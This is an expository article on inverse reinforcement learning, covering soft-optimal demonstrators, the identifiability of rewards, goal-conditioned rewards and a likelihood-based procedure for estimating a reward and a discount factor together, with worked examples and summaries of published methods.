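# Learning a goal-conditioned reward and a discount factor from demonstrations, and when the pair can be identified

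## Inferring a demonstrator's reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer what a person or other agent is trying to achieve. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions that the agent produced while doing a task. The result is a reward function, r, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The method assumes that the demonstrator acts so as to collect a large sum of these numbers over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward function and trains a machine to collect as much reward as possible.

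Engineers infer a reward from behaviour when they cannot easily write it down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even putting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward function when the only input is camera images. A reward for driving is harder still to specify, though most adults can demonstrate driving. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences.

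Summing rewards over time requires a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. This is usually a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Standard methods take γ as given and learn one reward for one task. But people pursue different goals on different occasions, and some are more patient than others. A fuller method would learn a goal-dependent reward and the discount factor together.

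Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the problem in machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a probabilistic model of imperfect behaviour so that they could work with real driving data. Most current methods build on that model.

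### The decision process

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A walker who wants lunch chooses between two paths at a fork and has no other choices to make. The left path leads to a kiosk in one step, and the right path leads to a bridge in one step. From the bridge, the walker reaches a café in one more step with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the café is shut and the walker goes home hungry. Lunch gives a reward of 6 at the kiosk and 10 at the café, and all other rewards are zero. After lunch, the walker goes home and stays there.

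A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The walker wants a policy with a high expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the subscript counts steps. Two functions organise the calculation. V(s) is the best expected discounted sum from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the best expected sum if the first action is a. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties them together:

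Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the available actions

Lunch at the kiosk comes after one step, so Q(fork, left) = 6γ. The café comes after two steps and is open nine times in ten, so Q(fork, right) = 9γ². With γ = 0.9 these values are 5.4 and 7.29, and the walker should turn right. With γ = 0.5 they are 3 and 2.25, and the walker should turn left. The preference switches at γ = 2/3. A γ nearer 1 in effect gives the walker a longer planning horizon.

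### Why an optimal demonstrator reveals little

In the inverse problem, an observer knows the transition probabilities and tries to infer the reward from the behaviour. Suppose the walker turns right every day, and the observer knows that γ is 0.9 and that the walker never errs. The observer can then infer only that lunch at the café is worth at least 1.23 times lunch at the kiosk. Rewards of 10 for the café and 6 for the kiosk satisfy this, as do 1,000 and 6, or 0 and 0.

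A constant reward is a solution to every problem of this kind, because every course of action then collects the same total and any behaviour is optimal. Cao and colleagues give a second solution that always works, which assigns any positive reward to the observed action in each state and zero to all other actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that observing the agent in more environments does not rule out the constant reward. Any algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with no preferences would misjudge some agents that do have preferences.

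The feasible set contains every reward that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward in this set that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a similar approach. It warns that a linear-programming solver may return a constant reward because of how it breaks ties, so it adds constraints and then picks the reward with the widest gap between the demonstrators' returns and those of a poor baseline, such as acting at random. These rules produce a usable reward, but they give no evidence that the demonstrator had that reward rather than another in the set.

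### The soft-optimal demonstrator

People do not take the same path every day, and this variation is informative about their reward. The standard model gives the demonstrator a second objective besides reward, which is the entropy of its choices. The entropy in state s, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of r + λH, where the temperature λ weights entropy against reward.

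The solution takes two steps. In a given state, the demonstrator chooses probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s,a) plus λH. Setting the derivative for each action to zero shows that Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) must be the same for every action, so the probabilities must be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). This is the softmax policy:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summing over the available actions b

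Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the value of the state:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

This equation and the unchanged equation for Q together form the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is always slightly larger. V and Q still depend on each other, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that each round of recomputing them multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the equations have exactly one solution.

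With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the gap of 1.89 between the walker's two options means the walker turns right on 87 per cent of days. With λ = 2, this falls to 72 per cent. The walker's choice becomes optimal as λ approaches zero and approaches a coin toss as λ grows. Multiplying λ and all the rewards by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so authors commonly set λ to 1 and measure reward in units of λ.

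A constant reward no longer explains every behaviour, because under it the walker would turn left and right equally often. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) extends this result from entropy to a wider family of penalties on the policy. The observer also learns how strong a preference is. If the walker turns right on 87 per cent of days, the gap between the two Q values is about 1.9, whereas a perfectly optimal walker's choices would reveal only which value is larger. This estimate assumes that the walker chooses the worse turn less often as the gap grows, at the rate given by the softmax formula. If the walker turns left for some other reason, such as habit, the figure of 1.9 is wrong.

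The feasible set does not shrink to one reward either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the problem as ill-posed under three models of the demonstrator: optimal, soft-optimal, and a hybrid that puts the ordinary Q into the softmax formula. The hybrid demonstrator can err in its current choice but plans as though all its later choices will be optimal. At the fork, it behaves just like the soft-optimal walker because no later choices remain.

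### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The soft-optimal model leads to a practical algorithm, which Gleave and Toyer set out in full. The analyst describes each state and action by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For the walker, two features suffice, lunch at the kiosk and lunch at the café, and their weights are the two unknown rewards. The algorithm then repeats a short cycle:

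1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights to obtain a policy.
2. Compute how much of each feature, discounted by γ, that policy collects on average.
3. Compare these amounts with the demonstrator's, and raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of.

The algorithm stops when the two sets of amounts match. Many policies may match them, and it finds the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions to the data. If the reward is linear in its features, the same cycle also increases a form of the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under the model. Treating the method as likelihood maximisation lets analysts replace the linear reward with a neural network. They then lose the maximum-entropy justification, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well.

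The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, including the randomness of the environment. That biases the model towards gambles, so it would infer that the walker somewhat likes the uncertain bridge. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

The discount factor γ enters both the soft Bellman equation and the feature totals, but no step of the cycle updates it. Simply adding such a step would not work, because when γ is below 1 the algorithm maximises a discounted likelihood, in which the log-probability of the action at step t has weight γᵗ. Log-probabilities are never positive, so lowering γ would improve the score just by reducing the weight on later actions, whether or not the demonstrator was impatient.

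### The same equations in economics

Economists reached this model earlier, from a different starting point. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. When two buses have the same recorded mileage, he may replace one engine and keep the other. Economists attribute the difference to information missing from the record, such as a noise Zurcher may have heard in one of the engines.

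In the resulting model, which economists call dynamic discrete choice, the payoff from an action is r(s,a) plus a taste shock ε(a) that the decision-maker sees and the observer does not. Zurcher always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), and his choices look random only because the observer cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail) with mean zero and scale λ, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that he chooses each action. The expected value of the best option is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), so the soft Bellman equation also follows. Rawat and Rust, who write β for γ and σ for λ, show that the entropy term in the machine-learning version equals the average payoff from the shocks in the economists' version.

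Kang proves that, with matching scales, the same reward and discount factor produce the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions under both explanations. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which explanation is true. The economists' explanation is easier to believe for human demonstrators, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would value the entropy of their own choices. But the economists' explanation requires the shocks to be independent from one step to the next, which fails if the walker quarrels with the kiosk owner and stays away for a month. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience.

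Rust's estimation method also resembles the maximum-entropy cycle. His nested fixed point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation in an inner loop for each trial reward, while an outer loop searches for the reward that makes the recorded decisions most likely.

### Estimation, identification and the fixed discount factor

One of the two kinds of uncertainty in any inferred reward is estimation error, which comes from limited data and shrinks as more data are collected. If the walker makes 87 right turns in 100 lunches, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points; after 10,000 lunches, the error is about a third of a point. Cao and colleagues show that simple counting recovers both the policy and the transition probabilities exactly as the data grow without limit, provided that every action keeps recurring in every state.

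A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The rewards at the fork are not identifiable. Starting from weights of zero, the maximum-entropy cycle settles at about 1.0 for the café and −1.3 for the kiosk. These weights reproduce the 87 per cent perfectly, but the true rewards are 10 and 6, and observing ten thousand more lunches would not bring the estimates closer to the true rewards. Kang stresses that such failures come from the model, not from any particular estimator. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy leaves one free number per state in the reward even when the observer knows γ.

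An unknown γ adds to the ambiguity. With the kiosk fixed at its true value of 6, a walker with γ = 0.9 who values the café at 10 turns right on 87 per cent of days, and so does a walker with γ = 0.5 who values it at 21.7. The simplest solution is to fix γ before looking at the data. Rawat and Rust report that researchers often treat it as known, though some estimate it jointly with the reward. Machine-learning papers tend to fix γ in the problem statement. For example, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* lists γ with the states and transition probabilities as part of the given environment, rather than as a trait of the demonstrator.

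Rust's study tested whether Zurcher was myopic, with a γ of zero, or looked ahead. Ferrall (2023) found discrepancies in how the original study and later archives had transformed the data, but his replication of the six main tests gave essentially the same p-values. Such tests compare fixed values of γ under an assumed form for the costs, and a different form could favour a different value.

Fixing γ does little harm when the aim is to copy the demonstrator in the same surroundings. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can come close to an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. But researchers usually want a reward, and not just a copy of the policy, so that they can predict or train behaviour in situations the demonstrations do not cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose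 reward is learned from city traffic. If the estimated reward mixes the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but fail on country roads.

A wrong γ can cause the same kind of failure at the fork. Suppose the walker has γ = 0.5 and values the café at 21.7, but the analyst fixes γ at 0.9 and so infers a value of 10. If the bridge then closes and the detour adds two steps, the analyst predicts that the walker will still go to the café on 62 per cent of days, but the true figure is 14 per cent. A machine trained on the analyst's reward and discount factor would take the detour to fetch the walker's lunch from the café, even though the walker would prefer to eat at the kiosk.

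## Rewards that depend on a goal

A goal-conditioned reward, r(s,a,g), depends on the goal g as well as the state s and the action a. The walker at the fork has so far had one goal, lunch, but might take the other path on another day to post a letter. An analyst who fitted one reward to both days would infer that the walker mildly likes both destinations. A goal-conditioned reward can instead be high at the café on the first day and at the letterbox on the second.

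### One ordinary problem for each goal

A goal-conditioned decision process adds a set of possible goals to the ordinary one, with a probability distribution that supplies a goal for each episode. The policy π(a|s,g) can depend on the goal. The transition probabilities do not, because the left path leads to the kiosk whatever the walker wants. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s,a,g) = r(s,a,g) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′,g), summing over next states s′

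The same g appears on both sides of the equation. If the goal stays fixed during an episode, the equations for one goal do not involve the values for another, so the process splits into one ordinary decision problem per goal. An analyst could sort the demonstrations by goal and run the maximum-entropy cycle on each group, but each resulting reward would be as ambiguous as before. Goals can help identify γ only through what the separate problems share: their transition probabilities, any common form the analyst gives the reward, and the demonstrator's γ, if patience does not vary with the goal.

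The split fails when goals follow one another within an episode. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022) turns one demonstration into a series of goals, such as successive torso positions for a simulated humanoid learning to stand up. The humanoid can reach the first position by jumping, but then fall and be unable to reach the second. The paper therefore adds the index of the current goal to the state. This restores an ordinary decision process, in which value propagates from later goals to earlier ones.

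The analyst must also decide what counts as reaching a goal. If the goal is an exact state, a robot that has to move a cube must also match the arm's position and speed in that state. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) instead defines a goal as a set of states that match on chosen variables, such as the cube's position. This raised the average success rate across the paper's simulated manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms from 24.5 to 55.0 per cent. It made almost no difference in a simple maze (47.2 against 47.5 per cent), where the state contained little besides the relevant position.

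### What the value function measures

Researchers usually choose among four forms of reward. The table gives the value of a state from which the agent is sure to reach the goal in n steps.

| Reward | Value n steps from the goal | Value at n = 100, γ = 0.99 | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere, ending at the goal | γⁿ | 0.37 | Discounted distance |
| −1 in every state until the goal, then 0 | −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), or −n if γ = 1 | −63 | Minus the steps left, if γ = 1 |
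| (1 − γ)γ times the probability that the next state is the goal | γⁿ, if the agent then stays | 0.37 | Discounted future probability of being at the goal |
| A learned network r(s,a,g) | No general formula | Depends on the network | Discounted sum of the network's outputs |

The first two forms rank all policies identically at any γ below 1, because when the number of steps T is uncertain, the first gives the expected value E[γᵀ] and the second gives (E[γᵀ] − 1)/(1 − γ). But their scales differ. At γ = 0.99, differences in expected reward are 100 times larger under the second form, so a soft-optimal demonstrator with the same temperature λ would make far fewer errors.

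The second form measures expected steps only at γ = 1. Suppose the walker can reach the post office on foot in exactly 20 minutes, or take a bus that needs 10 minutes half the time and 32 minutes otherwise, which is a minute slower on average. With γ = 0.9 per minute, the walker should still take the bus, because discounting makes the gain from arriving early outweigh the loss from arriving late. With γ = 0.99 or γ = 1, the walker should go on foot. When travel times are certain, the shortest path is best at every γ between 0 and 1, so a demonstrator who takes it reveals nothing about γ. The undiscounted form also fails if the agent may never arrive, because the expected number of steps is then infinite.

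With the third form of reward, Q(s,a,g) equals the probability that the agent is at the goal at a random future time, which is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. When γ is 0.99, this time is 99 steps ahead on average. Eysenbach and others stated this theorem in 2022, and Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*. The proof is to write Q as a sum in which each future step contributes its discount weight times the probability of being at the goal then. The reward also contains γ, so changing γ changes the reward.

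The learned network can represent goals that no one knows how to write as a success test. However, its values have no natural unit, and they are not guaranteed to be highest at the goal.

### Ending the problem at the goal

In the first form, a walker who reached the letterbox and stayed there would collect a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. The usual remedy is to make the discount depend on the goal. Chenu and colleagues write it as

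γ(s,g) = 0 if s = g, and γ otherwise

In the Bellman equation, this factor multiplies the value of the state that follows s. Once the agent is at the goal, the factor is zero, so later rewards add nothing to the value, as if the episode had ended. Using the discount to end the episode leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, which is convenient because the episode may end at a street corner for one goal but continue through it for another.

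The demonstrator's γ is the discount factor that applies before the goal is reached. The zero that applies on arrival does not reflect impatience, and an analyst who wrongly treats arrival as an ordinary step may misjudge γ.

The probability form normally has no such cut-off, so an agent scores more the longer it stays at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a goal in 100 steps and stays there scores 0.37, while one that passes through once scores 0.0037. This form therefore suits a walker who wants to get home and stay there better than one who only needs to stop briefly to deliver a letter.

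### Choosing γ to make learning work

When engineers write the goal reward themselves, they generally choose γ to suit the learning algorithm. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) shows in a simplified setting that useful differences between values far from the goal can become small relative to estimation error. In the −1 form, one extra step changes the value by γⁿ when the goal is n steps away. At 500 steps, that change is 0.007 if γ is 0.99, where values can approach −100, and 0.08 if γ is 0.995, where they can approach −200.

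Researchers therefore raise γ for larger environments. *Mollified Value Learning* (2026) uses 0.99 by default and 0.995 for its humanoid mazes and a giant maze. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) reports 0.99 for medium environments and 0.995 for larger ones. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which introduces the JaxGCRL set of simulated tasks, uses 0.97 for one algorithm and 0.99 for the rest. Researchers chose these values to suit the size of a maze or the algorithm, so there is no reason to expect a human demonstrator to share them.

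### Learning a reward from instructions and demonstrations

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) learn a reward network whose goal input is a written command. The tasks are set in simulated houses, and each command has the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". The network receives the command and four small images of the agent's surroundings, one for each compass direction, and outputs a reward. They train it with the maximum-entropy cycle, taking one task and its ten demonstrations at a time. They use the known layout of the house to compute the best policy exactly, then adjust the network, whereas the original cycle adjusts feature weights.

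The same network is used for all the houses, so it must learn to recognise a cup or a bedroom and cannot just memorise where each one is. Training requires the layout, but the learned reward can be computed from only images and a command.

Fu and colleagues tested the reward by giving it to an exact planner. The planner completed 51.9 per cent of new tasks in familiar houses and 36.4 per cent of tasks in new houses. A network trained to copy the optimal policy completed 19.6 and 8.5 per cent. The command specifies the goal, and the planner can work out a new route for each house, whereas the copied policy has to produce the route from the images alone. On tasks that involved moving objects, a common fault of the reward was that it rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down.

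The results were much worse without an exact planner. Using the reward inferred from demonstrations, a standard learning algorithm that did not know the layout succeeded on only 8.0 per cent of tasks in new houses. Exploration was part of the difficulty, since the algorithm did little better, at 9.2 per cent, with a network fitted directly to the true reward. When Fu and colleagues added guidance computed from the layout, the success rate rose to 57.5 per cent with the directly fitted reward, but only to 14.9 per cent with the inferred one. They suggest that the inferred reward contains small spurious variations, which barely affect an exact planner but mislead a learner that has not yet found the goal.

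Fu and colleagues sampled the demonstrations from a computed optimal policy for a reward of 10 on success, rather than collecting them from people. Their solvers used γ = 0.99, so the experiment could not show what happens when the analyst's γ differs from the demonstrator's.

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, replace the templates with instructions that people wrote, averaging 29 words, for routes through 90 real buildings. They also drop the exact planner. Their method trains a policy against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The discriminator gives the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

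D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s,g)), where f = r(s,a,g) + γh(s′,g) − h(s,g)

Here r is the learned reward and h is a second network. The two h terms are potential shaping, so they leave the optimal policy at that γ unchanged. They can also absorb parts of f that do not belong in the reward. The policy then trains on r and produces new routes, and the discriminator trains again on those routes.

This basic version did only slightly better than copying the demonstrator, with success rates of 44.9 and 44.5 per cent in familiar buildings. Success meant stopping within three metres of the target. Zhou and Small then added a goal generator, a network that takes a route and writes an instruction for it. They used it to reword the instructions for the demonstrations, to write instructions that matched routes the policy had actually taken, and to create new goals for practice. Success rose to 53.0 per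 cent in familiar buildings and 35.7 per cent in new ones, compared with 30.0 per cent for copying in new buildings. Further practice in the new buildings, using only generated instructions, raised success there to 49.1 per cent.

When Zhou and Small used the generator only to write instructions for the policy's own routes, and added these pairs as positive examples, success in familiar buildings fell to 42.7 per cent. Generated instructions then appeared only among the positive examples, so the discriminator gave any generated instruction a high reward, regardless of what the agent did. A goal-conditioned reward can thus fit its training data by depending on the wording of the goal and not on the behaviour.

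Zhou and Small fix the discount factor γ at 0.99. People wrote the instructions, but the simulator computed the routes as shortest paths between two points, so these demonstrations contain no evidence of how much anyone discounted future rewards.

### Inferring the goal instead of the reward

If the analyst assumes that the demonstrator wants to reach some state and fixes the form of the reward, the only unknown is the goal. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) builds a method on this idea, using the probability form of the reward, r(s,a,g) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = g | s,a), where s′ is the next state. The learner has to find only a few numbers, such as the coordinates of a position, whereas Fu and colleagues had to train a whole network from demonstrations.

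The method trains without demonstrations. The agent picks rarely visited states from its own experience as goals and practises reaching them. A contrastive network learns to distinguish states that followed a given action from states elsewhere in the data, which yields an estimate of the discounted future probability of each goal. The policy trains on that estimate plus an entropy bonus. Because the goal of each attempt is known, a third network can learn to predict the goal from the trajectory. Given a single demonstration, the agent uses this network to predict the demonstrator's goal, then runs its policy towards it.

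The guess has to allow for how hard each goal is to reach. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal g given a trajectory is proportional to

p(g) exp(Σ r(s,a,g) − log Z(g)), summing over the steps of the trajectory

where p(g) is the prior probability of the goal and Z(g) is large for goals that trajectories tend to reach anyway. Wantlin and colleagues illustrate the need for Z(g) with two states. One action stays in the first state, while the other moves to the second with probability one half, and the second state has no exit. A demonstrator who wants the second state keeps choosing the risky action. If γ is below 2/3, the discounted time in the first state is nevertheless larger. An existing method called forward-backward representations, which infers reward from visits, would conclude that the demonstrator wanted to stay put. With γ = 0.9 it would get the right answer, so here the analyst's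 choice of γ decides which goal the method infers.

Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method is consistent, meaning it recovers the correct distribution over goals. The proof assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward of this form and that training has produced the optimal policy. It also uses the formula above, which sums rewards without discounting, whereas the practising agent maximises a discounted sum. The guarantee therefore does not cover a demonstrator whose γ differs from the agent's.

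In tests with a simulated arm, a pushing task and a four-legged robot, the method imitated demonstrators better than forward-backward representations and the other baselines did. Wantlin and colleagues sampled 2,000 goals, but the demonstrators were trained policies, and they trained each type of policy with only one random seed. After they extended the goal to include velocity, the method also outperformed the baselines at imitating a robot rewarded for running, jumping or flipping. They acknowledge that not every reward can be described as reaching a goal. For example, if someone walks along a river because they enjoy the path itself, there is no correct goal for the method to find. They use JaxGCRL's settings unless they state otherwise, so γ is 0.99.

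### Time and progress as robot rewards

Robot researchers have recently trained much larger models to judge how close a robot is to finishing a task. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes an instruction and a set of video frames and predicts the time remaining. The target for a frame at time t is max(0, t_G − t), where t_G is the completion time. Because timestamps provide the labels, they could use more than 7,000 hours of robot and human recordings, cut into about 3 million clips.

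The target corresponds to the −1 form with no discount (γ = 1), measured in seconds. It measures how long the demonstrator took rather than how long the task requires, so if someone pauses for ten seconds, every earlier frame counts as ten seconds further from the goal. The assumption that time is what matters is therefore built into the model, not inferred from behaviour.

The model's predictions are still useful as a reward. On 976 trajectories from six unfamiliar datasets, its ranking of good and bad attempts had an average Kendall correlation of 0.704 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best earlier model, which also learned from comparisons between attempts, scored 0.655. During training, the model saw frames in shuffled order. Without the shuffling, the correlation fell to 0.159, because the model could infer the time remaining from a frame's place in the sequence.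 When Huang and colleagues turned the predictions into a shaping reward for real robots learning by trial and error, the robots' success rate rose from 52.5 to 72.5 per cent.

Estimates of progress can mislead after a mistake, since a robot that has just dropped a cup beside the sink may look nearly finished. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores movement instead of position. Its model uses the instruction and recent frames to predict how the scene would change over the next half-second in a successful attempt. The reward depends on how well the actual change matches this prediction in direction and size.

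The reward was tested on 400 real-robot trajectories, of which 166 were failures. It scored a random success above a random failure 95 per cent of the time, while two progress-based models did so 93 and 41 per cent of the time. Removing the instruction lowered the reward's figure to 80 per cent, which shows that the reward uses the goal. The reward formula contains no γ, which enters only when a robot's policy maximises the discounted sum of these scores. None of these goal-conditioned methods estimates γ from the demonstrations.

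## Estimating the reward and the discount factor together

To learn γ as well as a goal-conditioned reward, an analyst can search for the pair that makes the recorded actions most probable. No published method appears to do this, so the procedure below combines parts of existing methods. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses the maximum-entropy model to fit a reward that depends on a spoken or written preference. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate the transition probabilities along with the reward, since the demonstrator's policy depends on both. The policy also depends on γ, and Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, estimate γ along with a reward that has no goal input.

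### The joint likelihood

Suppose that every demonstration comes with its goal g, and that the reward r(s,a,g) has adjustable parameters θ, such as feature weights. For any trial θ and γ, the soft Bellman equation for each goal gives Q, V and the policy. The log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions:

L(θ,γ) = Σ log π(a|s,g) = Σ [Q(s,a,g) − V(s,g)]/λ, summing over all recorded steps

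The transition probabilities do not depend on θ or γ, so the score can omit them. The score weights every step equally, unlike the discounted likelihood of the maximum-entropy cycle, so it cannot improve just because γ falls.

The analyst can set λ to 1 as usual, unless the reward has a fixed size, such as 1 at the goal. In that case, λ becomes an unknown too.

### The gradient in γ

To improve a trial γ, the analyst needs to know how a small change in it would alter L. Write D(s,g) for the derivative of V(s,g) with respect to γ. Differentiating the two parts of the soft Bellman equation gives

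∂Q(s,a,g)/∂γ = Σ P(s′|s,a) [V(s′,g) + γD(s′,g)], summing over next states s′

D(s,g) = Σ π(a|s,g) ∂Q(s,a,g)/∂γ, summing over actions a

These equations have the form of a Bellman equation for a fixed policy, in which the expected next value takes the place of the reward. They are linear in D, so a computer can solve them directly. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

∂L/∂γ = Σ [∂Q(s,a,g)/∂γ − D(s,g)]/λ, summing over all recorded steps

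An observed action raises the estimate of γ if its value grows faster with γ than the average value of the available actions does.

For the walker with γ = 0.9, the derivative of Q is 6 for the left path and 16.2 for the right. The average, weighted by the walker's choice probabilities, is 14.86, so with λ = 1 each right turn adds 1.34 to the gradient and each left turn subtracts 8.86. These contributions cancel when the walker turns right on 87 per cent of days, as they should at the true pair.

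The full procedure is:

1. Choose starting values for θ and for a number u, and set γ = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This logistic transform keeps γ between 0 and 1 whatever the value of u.
2. For each goal, solve the soft Bellman equation. If the task ends at the goal, leave out all later value there.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions to get L.
4. For each goal, solve the linear equations for D. Solve similar equations for the derivatives with respect to θ, with ∂r/∂θ in place of the expected next value.
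5. Add up the gradients over the recorded steps, and multiply the one for γ by γ(1 − γ) to turn it into a gradient in u.
6. Move θ and u a small step uphill, and repeat from step 2 until L stops rising.
7. Start again from several other values of γ, and keep the pair with the highest L.

If the reward formula contains γ, as the probability form does, step 4 must also include the term ∂r/∂γ. If the reward at the goal does not depend on γ, D is zero there, because changing γ does not change the value of being at the goal.

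The procedure uses one γ for all goals, so demonstrations of different goals can contribute to the same estimate. The discount factor can instead depend on the goal, as in *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (2024), but each goal would then need its own u. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and a second paper by Giwa and Lee, *A Marginal Log-Likelihood Approach for the Estimation of Discount Factors* (2021), give each demonstrator a separate γ.

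### Giwa and Lee's estimator

Giwa and Lee motivate their method with a five-state example. An agent in state S1 can move to S4 for a reward of 1. It can also get a reward of 10 in S5, but only by passing through S2, where it loses 8, and S3, where it gains nothing. With γ = 0.35, the agent moves to S4. Giwa and Lee ran the standard maximum-entropy algorithm on this behaviour with γ set to 0.9. The inferred rewards were 0.5 at S2, 5.0 at S3, −0.1 at S4 and 9.9 at S5. The best policy under these rewards moves from S1 to S2 instead of S4.

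The wrong γ only partly explains this failure, which also required the algorithm to infer a gain at S2 where the true reward is a loss. With the true rewards and γ = 0.9, moving to S4 is worth 0.9, while the route to S5 is worth −8 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9³, or 0.09. The true rewards would therefore have reproduced the agent's choice even at the wrong γ, and the preference switches to S5 only when γ is above about 0.95.

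Giwa and Lee's likelihood assigns a probability to a whole trajectory and not to each action. They look for the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy whose average discounted features match the demonstrator's. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

p(τ) = exp(U(τ))/Z, where U(τ) = Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)

Here φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at step t, θ holds their weights, and Z is the sum of exp(U) over all possible trajectories. Both gradients compare the demonstrations with the model's predictions:

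- For θ, the gradient is the demonstrations' average of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ), minus the model's expected value of the same sum.
- For γ, it is the demonstrations' average of Σ t γᵗ⁻¹ θ·φ(sₜ), minus the model's expected value of the same sum.

The factor t γᵗ⁻¹ is the derivative of γᵗ. If the demonstrator collects more late reward than the model predicts, the second gradient tends to be positive and the estimate of γ rises. A penalty keeps γ between 0 and 1. In trials with penalty settings from −5 to 15, the penalty had no effect unless γ came close to 0 or 1.

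Giwa and Lee tested the method in three simulated environments. The first was a five-by-five grid in which moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The second was a car that must rock back and forth to climb a steep hill, with its position and speed divided into 400 states. The third was a grid of 121 states in which the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. In each case, they chose a reward and a γ, computed the optimal policy, sampled trajectories from it, and tried to recover the reward and γ from the trajectories.

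On the small grid, the estimated γ was generally within 0.02 of the true value when few states had a reward, and within 0.03 when many did. In one case, where the true γ was 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 with 150 trajectories to 0.80 with 240. With the coloured objects, the method recovered a γ of 0.45 exactly and estimated 0.88 as 0.89, although the true reward was not linear in the features. The error in γ in this environment was at most about 0.02 with 200 trajectories. The learned reward was less accurate than the learned γ here, particularly where the true reward was negative.

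All these data were simulated. The results therefore show that the method can work when the analyst knows the transition probabilities and has suitable features, but not that it can measure a person's patience. The simulated agents also acted optimally, whereas the likelihood assumes that they sometimes err.

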